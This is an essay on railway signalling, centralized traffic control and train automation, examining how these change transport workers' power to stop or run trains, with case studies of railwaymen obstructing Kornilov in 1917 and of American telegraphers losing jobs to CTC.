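# Centralized traffic control, driverless trains and the leverage of transport workers

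## How trains are moved and who can stop them

A railway runs only while some people decide which train goes first and others set the track, drive the trains and maintain the equipment. Anyone who seizes power unlawfully, as in a military coup, needs these workers because troops, fuel and food travel by rail in much of the world. They have sometimes refused to cooperate, as in August 1917, when Russian railwaymen held up the trains taking General Kornilov's troops towards Petrograd. Since the 1920s, railways have moved the work of directing traffic from thousands of small posts to control centres, where a fairly small staff sets routes over a large area. Some trains now run with nobody on board. Whose cooperation would a usurper need today, and has automation made it easier to do without everyone else's?

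### The jobs that move a train

Steel wheels on steel rails get, on average, about an eighth of the friction that a road vehicle gets, according to the university textbook *Railway Signalling Principles* (Pachl, 2021). A train may therefore need far more distance to stop than its driver can see. Because drivers cannot keep trains apart by sight, somebody outside the train has to give permission to enter each stretch of track.

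Giving that permission involves two jobs. One is deciding which trains go where and when, and which ones wait. In North America a dispatcher does this. The other is setting the route, which means moving the points (the movable rails that steer a train from one track to another, which Americans call switches), locking them, and clearing the signal. In Britain a signaller does this in a signal box or a control centre. The division varies, and on some quiet lines a dispatcher gives permission by radio while the train crews move the points by hand.

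Trains also depend on drivers, and on other workers whose jobs few people notice until the work stops. Maintenance staff look after track, points and signals. Others keep the electricity on, for the signals as well as for electric trains. A power failure can knock out signalling over a very large area, according to *Signals explained* (2018), a guide from Network Rail, the public body that runs most of Britain's tracks. When a component breaks, it is very often beside the track, so someone has to travel to it and repair it while trains stand at red signals.

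Managers can fill some of these jobs much faster than others, as an incident in 1851 illustrates. Charles Minot, superintendent of the Erie Railroad, was on a westbound train that had to wait at Turner, New York, for an eastbound train from Goshen, fourteen miles away. According to RailsWest's *Telegraph Enables More Flexible Train Order Operation*, Minot telegraphed Goshen, learned that the other train had not left, ordered the operator there to hold it, and gave his own train's crew a written instruction to proceed. The engineer, Isaac Lewis, refused twice because the rules of the day forbade it. Lewis moved to the rear seat of the rear car, and Minot, who had experience as an engineer, drove the train to Goshen himself.

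Minot's note was the first American train order, a written instruction to a train crew. In later practice, the dispatcher sent such orders by telegraph and a telegrapher at a station handed them to the crew. Lewis's refusal hardly hindered Minot, because a qualified replacement was already on the train. But if the operator at Goshen had refused, Minot could not have held the eastbound train from fourteen miles away.

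### From signal boxes to control centres

Railways usually keep trains apart by block working, which divides a line into block sections and admits one train at a time to each. The online guide *Absolute Block* describes the older British procedure. When a train is waiting at signal box A, the signaller there asks the signaller at the next box, B, by bell code whether the line is clear. If it is, the signaller at B repeats the code and turns a handle that moves an indicator in both boxes to "Line Clear", and the signaller at A can then clear the signal. When the train enters the section, the signaller at A sends another code and the signaller at B turns the handle to "Train on Line". The signaller at B reports the section free only after seeing the tail lamp on the last vehicle, which proves that no part of the train has stayed behind in the section.

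The signaller at the far end of each section controls entry to it. A cannot send a train unless B agrees, and usually an electric lock holds A's signal at danger until B does. One signaller who refuses, or who stays at home, can hold up every train that needs to pass. Railways needed a great many signallers because those in mechanical boxes moved the points by muscle power, through rods or wires, which worked over only about 400 metres. A large station might need several boxes. Nicholson (2020), in *A beginner's guide to signalling with semaphores*, wrote that around 11% of Network Rail's system still used this method.

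Automatic block signals replaced signallers at posts whose only task was to keep trains apart. In the usual design, a current runs through the rails, a train's axles short-circuit it, and the signal behind the train stays red until the section is clear. This is safe only on plain track, because where there are points or crossing routes, something else must also ensure that two trains cannot meet.

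An interlocking is equipment that prevents conflicting or unsafe combinations of signals and points. A signal will clear only when the interlocking has locked all the points on the route in the right position and locked out every conflicting movement. The first interlockings were frames of mechanical levers. Relays began to take over the logic in the 1920s and computers in the 1980s. Once electric motors moved the points, the 400-metre limit on working them mechanically no longer mattered. Interlocking makes it safe for one person to control many junctions without seeing them, which allows a railway to close local signal boxes, although interlocking alone removes no jobs. In centralized traffic control (CTC), the American form of this remote control, a dispatcher works the signals and points of a long stretch of line from one panel, without train orders.

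Automatic route setting goes further by taking over the signaller's routine work inside the control centre. A computer follows the timetable and requests a route for each approaching train, and the interlocking checks the request as it would check one from a person. In Pachl's account, when a route will not set, a human operator still works out why, decides whether it is safe to override the equipment, and, if the screen does not show the position of the points, sends a maintainer to secure them on the spot.

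### Grades of automation

None of this affects the driver. Driving has a separate scale, the grade of automation (GoA), which runs from GoA1, where a driver drives by hand under the supervision of protective equipment, to GoA4, where the train needs no staff on board. *Implications of Increasing Grade of Automation* (Keevill, 2017), a transit engineer's conference presentation, lists which tasks pass from staff to equipment at each grade.

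| Grade | What the equipment does | What staff still do |
|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | Secures the route, keeps trains apart, brakes if the driver exceeds certain limits | Drive, watch the track, work the doors |
| GoA2 | Also accelerates and brakes | Watch the track from the cab, work the doors, start the train |
| GoA3 | Also guards against people and obstacles on the track | Work the doors, see the train off, handle emergencies, from anywhere on board |
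| GoA4 | Also works the doors, starts the train, puts trains into and out of service | Handle emergencies from the control centre, recover failed trains, maintain the system |

The last step in automation, from GoA3 to GoA4, does the most to reduce the number of people whose consent is needed to run a train. GoA2 changes the driver's work but not the number of drivers. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Automatic Driving (AD)* specifies that the driver is not responsible for the train's movements while the system is engaged, but that only the driver can engage it, so the train still can't run if the driver stays at home. GoA3 replaces the driver with an attendant, who presumably takes less time to train, but the train can't run without the attendant either.

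Even unattended operation (GoA4) needs staff. Keevill expects a considerable saving overall, but also expects operators to hire roving station attendants, security staff and additional maintainers, and to drive trains manually after some failures. So far, driverless trains run mostly on metros and a few special railways. According to Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership, a few projects on Europe's main lines have reached GoA2, and the higher grades still need development.

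### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose a government orders the trains to run and some of the staff refuse. How much traffic does it get?

Each train needs a driver, so if a share *q* of the drivers report for work, about *q* of the trains can run. A usurper can also choose which trains run, and would presumably put the troop trains first. Forty troop trains need about forty crews (more on a long journey), which may be a tiny fraction of the profession. Drivers who want to stop an army by refusing to drive it therefore have to be close to unanimous.

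A train that travels the whole line needs a signaller at every post, so one empty post closes the through route. If each of *n* posts has a signaller on duty with probability *p*, independently of the others, the through route is open with probability *p*ⁿ.

If each signaller turns up with probability *p* = 0.9, which is loyal by most standards, a line with 20 posts opens with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Moving the same work into 2 posts raises the probability to 0.9², or 81%, even though the signallers are no more obedient. For an even chance of opening the line, each signaller must be about 97% reliable with 20 posts, but only 71% reliable with 2. These figures are for a single shift. If three shifts of different people must turn up to keep the line open all day, the probabilities fall to 0.2% with 20 posts and 53% with 2. Jake Kelly of Network Rail drew the same contrast between train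 crew and signallers in the Transport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) to the British parliament, and called the signallers' side "binary".

Real lines can tolerate more absences than the formula implies. Many British boxes can "switch out", which means a switch disconnects the box's instruments and joins the sections on either side into one long section, with the signals left clear for through trains. Capacity falls but traffic continues. If 8 of the 20 boxes can do this, only 12 need staff, and the probability that the line opens rises from 12% to 28%. However, boxes that control a level crossing generally cannot switch out, and somebody has to operate the switch before leaving. With two separate lines of 20 posts each, the chance that at least one opens is about 23%. Trains can also still run on either side of a gap in the middle of a line, which matters to commuters but is little help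 in moving troops along the whole route.

When the normal control system is unavailable, railways can use slower manual methods, known as fallback operation. An operator can authorise a train to pass a red signal by a written or spoken instruction, and the driver then proceeds slowly enough to stop short of anything in view. Network Rail's *Signals and points failure* notes that staff can often secure failed points in one position so that trains can cross them. A determined government could probably get some military trains through this way, but it would need drivers willing to pass red signals and people out on the line to lock the points. Fallback operation brings back some of the scattered labour that the control centre had replaced, so during a serious disruption a line with 2 posts may need many more than 2 cooperative people.

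The more serious problem with *p*ⁿ is that it assumes signallers decide independently. Organised strikers vote, watch their colleagues, and go out together. In the extreme case, all the signallers act as one person who works with probability 0.9, so the line opens with probability 0.9 whether it has 20 posts or 2. Once they have decided to strike, the probability is zero in both cases. The formula perhaps fits the first hours of a coup, when no union has called a strike and each signaller privately decides whether to obey.

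The effect of a solid strike depends on how many replacements the railway needs. Over three shifts, a line with 20 posts needs 60 loyal and qualified people, while a line with 2 posts needs 6. Rest days and sickness push both figures up, and a busy control centre may have several desks, each of which counts as a post. Railways keep contingency staff, managers and others trained to do strikers' jobs. Finding 6 of them, perhaps among managers who used to be signallers, seems quite feasible. Finding 60 who each know a particular signal box is much harder, and a government that has just taken power may not know whom to ask.

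### The power to stop and the power to run

The literature on the leverage of people at such junctions concerns wages and unions far more than coups. Its central term is positional power, the leverage workers have because other work stops when theirs does. In *Positional Power and Propensity to Strike*, the Italian sociologist Luca Perrone (1983) examined whether workers with more of it strike more. He used Italy's input-output tables, which record what each industry supplies to the others, to estimate how far a strike in one would hurt the rest. Positional power turned out to have some effect on wages but little on the propensity to strike. Moody (2023), in *In Search of Worker Strategy*, suggests that for workers in strong positions the threat of a strike alone may have been enough. If so, a low number of strikes is poor evidence that a group of workers is weak.

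The sociologist Beverly Silver calls a similar idea workplace bargaining power, and distinguishes it from the power workers get from a tight labour market or from organisation. In *Forces of Labor*, Silver (2003) points out that a small number of well-placed activists on an assembly line can disrupt the output of a whole plant. A small number of transport workers can similarly disrupt a whole country. Transport is the largest category in Silver's database of labour unrest from 1870 to 1996, with 35% of all the mentions that name an industry, against 21% for manufacturing. The database counts mentions rather than strikers or days lost, so it may well give too much weight to stoppages that inconvenience many people.

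This power may not shrink with the workforce. Silver, in a reading of Marx, argues that when employers reorganise production to escape one form of workers' power, they create another that can cause more disruption. If 2 control desks replace 20 signal boxes, each remaining signaller can stop ten times as much railway. A similar question is disputed for Amazon's warehouses. The researcher Nantina Vgontzas has argued that AI-directed work there largely cancels the workers' positional power, while Moody finds many places where goods pass between machines and people and where a few people could hold everything up.

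The historian John Womack's central argument in *Labor Power and Strategy* (2023), a book of interviews and replies, is that production combines several technologies and is weakest where they connect. Womack also separates position from skill, a distinction that goes back to the American labour economist John Dunlop. Signallers can stop the line because of their position, and they are hard to replace quickly if their skills are scarce. Centralisation strengthens their position, but it may also remove much of the protection that scarce skills used to give, because only 6 replacements are needed instead of 60.

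Womack's critics add that neither is enough without allies. Dockworkers hold about as strong a position as anyone, yet Colombia's powerful national dockers' union collapsed when the government privatised the ports in the early 1990s (Fox-Hodess 2023, *No Magic Bullet*). Fox-Hodess argues that strategic workers provoke the state because their strikes reach so far, and that they need broad support to survive its response. Womack concedes part of this, saying that if the rest of the country is against the strikers, the other side could find civilian or military replacements within the week. A week is short in a wage dispute, but a coup can succeed or fail in a few days, so a week's stoppage might be enough for workers trying to stop one.

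Running trains is a separate power from stopping them, and much harder to get. Engineers design signalling to fail safe, so when information is missing, signals turn red and trains wait. Anyone who can break one necessary link can therefore stop a line, whether a signaller, an electricity worker, or an officer who clears the control room at gunpoint. To run the line, somebody has to get all the jobs done at once, hour after hour. Soldiers who occupy a control centre can stop trains immediately, but to run them they also need people who know how to work the control desks, a driver or attendant for every train below GoA4, and a maintainer willing to go out and repair a set of points that fails at night.

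## Russia, August 1917: railwaymen and telegraphists against Kornilov

In Russia in 1917, railwaymen at each station set the points and telegraphed the next station before they sent a train on. There was no control centre for a general to seize. In late August General Lavr Kornilov, the army's supreme commander, tried to move three cavalry divisions by rail to Petrograd (now St Petersburg), then the capital, to break up the elected councils there and take power. The leading trains stopped about 60 km short of the city, and the two sides never fought.

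The monarchy had fallen six months earlier. Alexander Kerensky led a Provisional Government that relied heavily on the soviets, the councils that workers and soldiers had elected. Kornilov thought this government too weak to dissolve the Petrograd Soviet and therefore unworthy of survival, writes the historian Lewis Siegelbaum, in *Kornilov Affair*. (Dates are in the Russian calendar of the time, 13 days behind the Western one.)

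The railwaymen had formed a national union in April. Augustine (1965), in *Russia's Railwaymen, July-October 1917*, calls it the largest labour association in the country and by far the best placed, since the railways carried troops to the front and grain to cities close to famine. In 1905 its illegal predecessor had led the general strike that forced the Tsar to grant a constitution. The union's executive committee was known by its Russian abbreviation, Vikzhel.

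The railwaymen had their own reasons to fear Kornilov. According to *The History of the Civil War in the U.S.S.R*, an official Soviet work, a ministerial circular in May had recognised their committees and let them check how managers ran the lines, while Kornilov wanted military rule on the railways. The Bruce Herald, a small New Zealand newspaper, reported his aim in *Korniloff's Reforms* (1917) about two weeks before the trains set out.

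### Two sets of orders

Kornilov's troop movements began as ordinary war traffic, and the railwaymen handled them as such. The Bolshevik leader Leon Trotsky writes in *The History of the Russian Revolution* that early in August Kornilov moved the Third Cavalry Corps and the Caucasian cavalry known as the Savage Division to railway junctions around Velikie Luki, supposedly as reserves for the defence of Riga. Woytinsky, a government commissar who helped organise the defence of Petrograd, writes in his memoir *Stormy Passage* that Boris Savinkov, who ran the war ministry under Kerensky, had secretly agreed that the corps should go on to the capital. How much Kerensky knew is still unclear.

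On 26 August Kornilov's headquarters at Mogilev ordered the divisions to start loading onto trains the next morning, bound for three towns just south of Petrograd. Kornilov expected the corps to be around the capital by the evening of 28 August. Under one of the orders, the troops were to continue by road if they had trouble on the railway. The orders appear in *Великая Октябрьская социалистическая революция* (Дмитренко and Кейрим-Маркус, 1960), a chronicle from the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

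On 27 August, Kerensky dismissed Kornilov by telegram and ordered all troop trains bound for the capital to return to their last stop. Kornilov refused to step down and told the troops to keep moving. Both men appealed to the country. Kerensky (1917), in *Kerenskii Adresses the Country*, announced that Kornilov had demanded all civil and military power, and Kornilov (1917), in *Kornilov Responds to Kerenskii*, called the first part of Kerensky's telegram a lie throughout. A stationmaster could now receive contradictory orders from the two men, but the order to stop the trains came from the legal government.

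Vikzhel set up a special bureau against Kornilov's troops the same day. On 28 August it telegraphed key points across the network (Rabinowitch 1976, *Bolsjevikerna kommer till makten*, the Swedish edition of *The Bolsheviks Come to Power*). It told staff to stop suspect telegrams and report the size and destination of any suspicious body of troops. They could halt the trains by any means, including withholding wagons, leaving their posts, blocking the line and tearing up the track. Vikzhel also encouraged them to hold up food bound for places Kornilov's supporters controlled. Kerensky and the soviets' central executive sent similar instructions at about the same time.

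All this travelled by telegraph. Kornilov's officers could hardly cut the railway's wires without stopping their own trains, and while the wires stayed up, any station could warn the next. The telegraph also meant that railwaymen at scattered posts did not have to decide separately whether to obey, as they do in the simple arithmetic of refusal. The soviets' executive kept a file of messages about Kornilov's units from railway committees, local soviets and others, which survives as *Telegrams, telephone messages, records of conversations on direct wire and notes* (1917).

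On 28 August Kerensky's circle in the Winter Palace heard a false report that the garrison at Luga had surrendered. That night they heard another false report, that a battle had begun 33 km from Petrograd, with dead and wounded on both sides.

### Three lines, four days

By 28 August the troop trains stretched over hundreds of kilometres on three main lines. Parts of two regiments of the Savage Division got furthest, reaching Vyritsa, on the line from Dno, that evening. Railwaymen had already blocked the way with wagons full of timber and torn up the rails for several kilometres beyond. According to Rabinowitch, the officers could no longer communicate properly with headquarters, the rest of their division, or General Krymov, who commanded the expedition.

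Agitators came instead, including nearly 100 sailors from a unit that had once served with the division as machine-gunners, and a Muslim delegation with a grandson of Shamil, who had led the Caucasian resistance to the Tsars. On 30 August the soldiers put up a red flag. According to Trotsky, an officer politely asked them to take it down in case somebody mistook it for a railway signal. The soldiers arrested him, and the next day the division voted to pledge loyalty to the government.

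On the Baltic line from Reval (now Tallinn), railwaymen at Narva held up the Ussuri Mounted Division for about seven hours on 28 August. Its first trains reached Yamburg late that evening and found the track ahead blocked and destroyed. The delay at Narva presumably gave people further up the line time to wreck the track. On 30 August Woytinsky stopped a Cossack motorcyclist carrying a message from the division's commander. The general reported that his men had heard rumours that they were going to fight the people of Petrograd and had asked their officers, who didn't know either. He had felt compelled to unload everything and billet the regiments in nearby villages.

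Krymov travelled with the First Don Cossack Division on the Warsaw line, and parts of it reached Luga on the evening of 27 August. The railwaymen there said they lacked locomotives. Krymov threatened them with bayonets and gave them half an hour to find some, which they did after some delay. But the line out of Luga was damaged, and so full of wagons that clearing it would take at least 24 hours. Soldiers from the 20,000-strong garrison surrounded the trains, and delegates talked to the Cossacks through the windows. Krymov moved his men several kilometres out of town on the evening of the 28th, but the agitators followed them into the villages. By the 30th some of the Cossacks were ready to arrest him. He accepted Kerensky's invitation to talk, drove to Petrograd, and shot himself the next day.

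Woytinsky's memoir differs from Rabinowitch's account of Luga. Peasants outside the town said on 30 August that the corps's scouts had come near it but never entered, and Woytinsky met part of the garrison marching away towards Petrograd. The garrison may have left after Krymov did. For earlier events, Woytinsky had only the peasants' word, so Rabinowitch, who drew on several accounts, is probably more reliable.

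Smaller acts of obstruction scattered the rest of the force. Regiments turned up in the wrong division, artillery went up a dead-end line, and telegraphists held back Kornilov's orders. According to Trotsky, parts of Krymov's army were spread over eight railways. General Krasnov, whom Kornilov had appointed to take over the cavalry corps, wrote that even regimental commanders did not know exactly where their squadrons were, and that the troops had no food or fodder.

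Kornilov's supporters in Petrograd were cut off as well. They planned to stage a fake Bolshevik riot once they received a coded telegram from the expedition. The telegram was sent on the morning of 29 August but arrived only that evening, when the cause was plainly lost. Rabinowitch does not say whether a clerk had held it back.

### How many people it took

Nobody counted the railwaymen who took part. Vikzhel had 40 members. More than 240 revolutionary committees formed across Russia between 27 and 30 August, and Rabinowitch cites a low estimate of 13,000 to 15,000 Petrograd workers organising to fight, but few of these people worked on the railway. The acts give a better idea of how many people were needed, though the numbers below are rough estimates.

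| Act | Fewest people who could do it | What it took to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Delay or copy a telegram | One telegraphist | A trusted telegraphist at the same station, and some reason for suspicion |
| Send a train up the wrong line | One stationmaster or pointsman | Finding the train, then a clear line back |
| Plead a lack of locomotives | A few depot staff with the same story | A credible threat and at least half an hour |
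| Jam the line with loaded wagons | An engine crew and a pointsman | An engine, empty sidings and, at Luga, about a day |
| Tear up several kilometres of rail | Dozens, with tools | A repair gang with spare rails |

The acts that one person could carry out were quick and easy to disguise as mistakes, but an alert officer could reverse most of them. Creating the obstacles that finally stopped the trains took gangs, because a single rail weighs several hundred kilograms, and the gangs had to finish before the trains arrived. Telegraphists mattered most here because they could warn the gangs early. A troop train at 30 km/h takes more than three hours to cover 100 km, so a telegram sent from 100 km down the line gave a gang three hours' start. This did not require a near-unanimous strike, and the trains would still have stuck at Luga if most railwaymen on the Warsaw line had stayed neutral.

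Accounts differ on how much of this Vikzhel directed. The official Soviet history credits the Bolshevik Party with leading the resistance, but that fits the railways poorly, since only two of Vikzhel's 40 members were Bolsheviks and one other sympathised with them. Trotsky writes that the railwaymen pushed ahead of a "bureaucratic and moderate" Vikzhel. However, he was in prison until 4 September and had reason to dislike Vikzhel, which pressed the Bolsheviks to share power after the October Revolution. In Rabinowitch's chronology, Vikzhel set up its bureau a day before the soviets sent the railwaymen any instructions.

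Rabinowitch also concludes that events moved too fast for a coordinated campaign, even around Petrograd. The main effect of Vikzhel's telegrams was probably to give permission and a list of methods to people who then decided for themselves what to do with the track outside their own station. A firmer answer would need better records. Augustine warned in 1965 that some of the archives were closed and that historians of the union depended on what Soviet editors chose to print.

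### The railway battalion

Kornilov's side had expected this kind of trouble. Woytinsky recalls that, because railwaymen had stopped the Tsar's train in March, a fully equipped railway engineering battalion went ahead of the corps. According to a report that reached Petrograd on the afternoon of 28 August, the battalion was in the first of nine trains passing Oredezh, on the line to Vyritsa. If the report was right, the Savage Division got stuck a few hours later despite having a battalion ahead of it that could repair the track.

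One battalion could not be on three lines at once. Even on the line where it was working, a gang with a few hours' start can lift rails faster than engineers can relay them, and it can begin again further on or behind the engineers. The battalion could do even less about the stations in its rear, where clerks were holding back messages and pointsmen were misrouting the trains that followed. Its soldiers could perhaps have worked a few of these stations, but then they would not have been repairing track. The precaution suited a single train that had to pass a single obstacle, but Kornilov needed to bring a whole cavalry force through many stations and keep it together.

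### Why the soldiers gave up

Kornilov's troops could still advance after the trains stopped. They were cavalrymen with their horses on board and orders to continue by road if the railway failed, and Petrograd was only a few days' ride away. Krymov considered marching from Luga. According to Rabinowitch, he gave up the idea when it became clear that the garrison would resist by force and that the Cossacks would not fight it, so the immediate cause of the failure was the soldiers' refusal to fight.

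Woytinsky thought the railways hardly mattered. When he first read the news, he called Kornilov's troops phantoms that would vanish before the first shot. A cavalry corps had no more firepower than an infantry regiment, and about ten thousand horsemen would have faced twenty times as many infantry with artillery. He was also sure that the men would have refused to fire. The defence commission he joined therefore planned to explain to the troops what Kornilov was using them for, and then to dig trenches so that any who came that far would have to choose between fighting and changing sides. According to Trotsky, the force was even weaker, as the Savage Division had only 1,350 fighters and was 600 rifles short.

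Woytinsky was probably right about how a battle would have gone, but Kornilov might not have needed one. Kerensky's ministers had resigned on 26 August, and on the evening of the 28th most of those still acting apparently wanted to replace him with General Alekseev, whom Kornilov might have accepted. Rabinowitch judges that Kerensky came very close to giving up his post, and Woytinsky was also inclined to believe the reports of despair in the Winter Palace. If the trains had kept to Kornilov's timetable, the corps would have been outside the city that evening, and Kerensky could well have handed over power before any soldier had to decide whether to shoot. By the 29th it was obvious that Kornilov had been bluffing.

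The delay also gave the agitators an audience, since they could hardly have won over men on moving trains. Soldiers who had sat in a siding for two days without food were willing to listen to anyone who could explain why. The secrecy of the operation helped too, because the officers had told their men nothing, or didn't know themselves. The delegates from Petrograd therefore brought news, and they had the government's announcement to prove it. In some units of the Ussuri Division, reading out Kerensky's proclamation was enough to persuade the men.

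So the railwaymen's part was probably necessary, but it would not have stopped soldiers who understood their orders and wanted to carry them out. Siegelbaum likewise names the railwaymen as key defenders alongside the armed workers and the Petrograd garrison. The German railwaymen who struck against the Kapp putsch in 1920 also acted alongside others, as part of a general strike.

### What Kornilov would have had to hold

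To run the trains without the railwaymen's consent, Kornilov would have had to hold the lines to Petrograd from Dno, Pskov and Reval, roughly 900 km in all. With a station every 12 km or so, there were about 75 stations, each with a telegraph and points that somebody had to work day and night. A picket of 20 soldiers at each station would have taken 1,500 men. Keeping gangs off the track in between would have taken another 3,600, at four soldiers per kilometre with half of them on duty at a time. These guesses are if anything too low, and they come to about half of Woytinsky's ten thousand horsemen, without counting guards for the engine sheds, the water towers, the bridges or the lines back to the front.

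Guards would have solved only part of the problem. Threats work well when the person making them can see the result. According to Дмитренко and Кейрим-Маркус, printers in Mogilev refused to set Kornilov's appeal to the troops until armed soldiers threatened to kill them. Krymov got his locomotives at Luga by similar means. But an officer who could not read Morse could not tell whether a telegraphist had sent an order, changed it, or added a warning for the next station. With three shifts a day, 75 stations would have needed about 225 reliable telegraphists and at least as many pointsmen who knew the local layout. Kornilov had only one battalion of railway engineers. His pickets of 20 men would also have spent days among the railwaymen, hearing the same arguments that won over the soldiers at Vyritsa and Luga.

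Two months later Kerensky was in Kornilov's position, trying to retake Petrograd from the Bolsheviks with part of the same cavalry corps. Woytinsky, now on the side that needed the trains, told Krasnov that perhaps thirty were on their way and that some would not get through, explaining that "the railroads are not in our hands."

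## American railways: how dispatchers' panels replaced telegraphers

Kornilov would have needed a few hundred loyal telegraphers to bring his trains to Petrograd, while American railways of the same period needed tens of thousands of people to direct their ordinary traffic. Sperry (1926), in *Directing Trains by Signals*, counted 5,400 dispatchers and another 59,600 employees, eleven for every dispatcher, who spent some or all of their time directing trains. Together they issued an estimated 130,000 train orders a day. Sperry was a signal engineer who wanted signals to replace written orders, so a high estimate would have suited the argument, but even half that number would have been a lot of orders. By 1960 the Southern Pacific was running more than 1,300 miles of line with 56 dispatchers and no train orders.

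### One order, seven people

On a single-track line, trains going in opposite directions can pass only where there is a second track, so somebody has to decide where they will meet. Sperry quotes order number 137, from 1925, which began "First No. 82 meet No. 89" and named the place. Two separate trains, called sections, were running as No. 82 that day, and the order applied only to the first.

The dispatcher usually sent the same words to two telegraphers, one at a station ahead of each train. Each telegrapher wrote out several copies, repeated the order back so that the dispatcher could catch mistakes, and set a signal to tell the approaching crew that orders were waiting. The conductor had to sign for an order on form 31, so the train had to stop. For an order on form 19, the telegrapher signed instead and took responsibility for delivering it, and the train only had to slow down for someone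 on board to grab the paper. The conductor and the engineer each received a copy. Arranging for two trains to meet therefore took at least seven people: the dispatcher, two telegraphers, and a conductor and an engineer on each train.

The engineer of No. 89 read order 137 aloud to the conductor in a strong wind, with a thumb over the word "First". No. 89 set off after the first section of No. 82 passed, and ran into the second section about three miles further on. The collision killed one person and injured 31. Everyone who handled the order before the engineer apparently did so correctly.

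A missing telegrapher did less harm than a missing signaller on a British line. Trains running on time could meet at their scheduled places without orders, and a dispatcher could often send an order to a station earlier on the route. But as Sperry points out, timetables did not provide for extra trains or for moving late ones promptly. A troop train arranged at short notice would be an extra and could hardly go anywhere without orders. Someone seizing power would therefore have depended on the telegraphers more than an ordinary passenger did.

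### Fostoria, July 1927

The New York Central stopped using train orders on one line because it was nearly full. The 40 miles of single track between Stanley and Berwick, in Ohio, carried coal bound for the Great Lakes. In 1926 the track carried 40 to 45 trains a day, which needed more than 150 orders, and the managers were considering a second track. They installed the first centralized traffic control (CTC) system instead. *Results of Centralized Control on N. Y. C*, by the division's superintendent, Brinkworth, describes how the system worked over its first three years.

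A dispatcher at Fostoria controlled the points at both ends of nine passing sidings and the signals that protected them. The installation had 32 sets of motor-driven points and 75 signals under the dispatcher's control, and another 30 signals between the sidings worked automatically. A separate wire ran from the dispatcher's office to each set of points, according to a short online history, *1927*.

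The dispatcher no longer had to write to anybody to arrange for two trains to meet. Suppose a loaded coal train is heading north and a train of empty wagons is coming south. The dispatcher chooses a siding that both will reach at about the same time, sets the points at its southern end to turn the coal train off the main track, and clears the signal. The coal train rolls slowly along the siding. Once it is clear of the main track, the dispatcher resets the points behind it and lets the empty train through. When the empty train has passed the northern end, the dispatcher sets the points there to let the coal train out. If the timing is good, neither train stops. The Fostoria dispatcher told Brinkworth that these non-stop meets had become so regular that they hardly attracted attention.

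The average speed of freight trains rose from 8.7 to 11.8 mph. The trains were slightly heavier than before, so the railway did not gain speed by shortening them, but $84,200 of track changes may have contributed. The signalling cost $455,000. Brinkworth reported a return of about 24% a year after interest, and thought that CTC raised the capacity of a single track by at least 40%. The line handled 55 trains on its busiest day, and the dispatcher noticed no excitement.

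Brinkworth thought it "needless to say" that the line no longer required telegraphers. A meeting between two trains now took five people instead of seven, and only the dispatcher was not on a train. If the motors failed, a crew could move the points by hand, but the rules required them to telephone the dispatcher for permission first. The dispatcher could now stop the whole line alone, but running it also took the train crews and the maintainers of 40 miles of wires and motors.

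### Where the Southern Pacific's telegraphers went

The Southern Pacific, which operated about 8,000 miles of line between Oregon and Texas, installed its first centralized traffic control (CTC) in 1930 and had 1,323.6 miles of it by 1960. Between 1955 and 1960 the number of its telegraphers fell from 1,689 to 1,068. In 1958 their union, the Order of Railroad Telegraphers, demanded that the company get its agreement before abolishing any more of their jobs, and in 1961 it called a strike. President Kennedy then appointed an emergency board, a panel of outsiders whose investigation postpones a strike under the Railway Labor Act. Emergency Board No. 138's *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (1961) is the best account of what had happened to the jobs.

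The 56 dispatchers on the CTC lines included 25 who covered for others on their days off. If each of the 56 worked five shifts a week and the panels ran day and night, about 13 were on duty at a time, each directing about 100 miles of railway. If stations were ten miles apart, the same lines would once have had about 130 telegraph posts, though some probably closed at night.

The telegraphers' union saw early that the panels were important, and in 1940 it asked the Southern Pacific to let its members operate them. The company refused, and the union dropped the claim two years later. Telegraphers shared this work on some other railways, but on the Southern Pacific it went to the dispatchers, who had their own union. The job of authorising trains there therefore passed from many telegraphers to a few dispatchers.

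The dates suggest that CTC was not the main cause of the job losses, though the emergency board called it a substantial and direct one. The company installed 715 miles of CTC between 1930 and 1956 and another 607 miles in 1959 and 1960. By April 1958, before the later installations, the number of telegraphers had already fallen to 1,320, which accounts for about 370 of the 621 lost jobs. Unless much of the older mileage dates from 1955 or 1956, something other than CTC must have eliminated most of those 370.

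Diesel engines also reduced the need for telegraphers. They could pull heavier loads, so the railway ran fewer trains, and they did not have to stop for water or for extra engines on steep climbs. With fewer trains and stops, there were fewer orders to deliver, and the railway closed telegraph offices that it had kept open mainly for that purpose. It had also halved the number of long-distance passenger trains on some routes. Moving station accounts to regional offices eliminated the jobs of 12 telegraphers and 97 clerks.

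Station closures probably mattered more than any of these, except perhaps the diesels. The company closed 160 stations between 1955 and July 1961, and 144 of them each had a single agent, who belonged to the telegraphers' class. Some agents had only a few hours' work a day. Closing such a station saved at least $6,000 a year, mostly the agent's salary.

The Chicago and North Western Railway had CTC on only 1% of its track, yet it cut its telegrapher positions by 36.9% between 1955 and 1960, according to Emergency Board No. 147's *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (1962). The Southern Pacific, with far more CTC, cut its telegraphers by 36.8%. The average for large American railways was about 20%. A railway could evidently cut telegraphers quickly with almost no CTC.

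Closing stations and installing CTC both reduced the number of telegraphers, but they had different effects on the leverage of those who stayed. When a railway closes a quiet station but keeps using train orders, trains still depend on the remaining telegraphers, each of whom handles orders for a longer stretch of line. CTC ends that dependence. If the Southern Pacific had lost telegraphers only through station closures, its last thousand might have been harder to do without than the original 1,689.

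The Southern Pacific settled in October 1961. TIME magazine reported that it did so to avoid a strike, which fits Moody's suggestion that well-placed workers often get results from the threat alone. The agreement limited job cuts to 2% a year from a base of 1,000 positions, and never faster than people resigned, retired, died or were dismissed for misconduct. But it exempted cuts due to CTC, the change that would let the railway run without the union's members. CTC projects the company had already approved would remove about 14 positions, and planned ones might remove 40 or 50 more.

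### Thirty days without the North Western

The Chicago and North Western had about 10,000 miles of line in nine Midwestern states. In December 1961, 1,139 of its employees, or 7.3% of its workforce, were telegraphers, a class that also included station agents and the staff of towers, the American equivalent of signal boxes. Nineteenth-century managers had placed its stations eight to ten miles apart so that a farmer could deliver a wagonload of grain and get home the same day. Trucks and paved roads had since taken much of that business, and new managers in 1956 began assigning two or more stations to a single agent. By October 1961 this had removed about 270 positions.

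The company was in poor financial shape. It estimated that keeping the telegrapher positions it had abolished since December 1957 would have cost $3.85 million in 1961, more than its net income for the year. The union replied that a good agent brought in more business than the job cost, and that the company was cutting jobs much faster than neighbouring railways. The union wanted the same veto over job cuts that it had demanded from the Southern Pacific.

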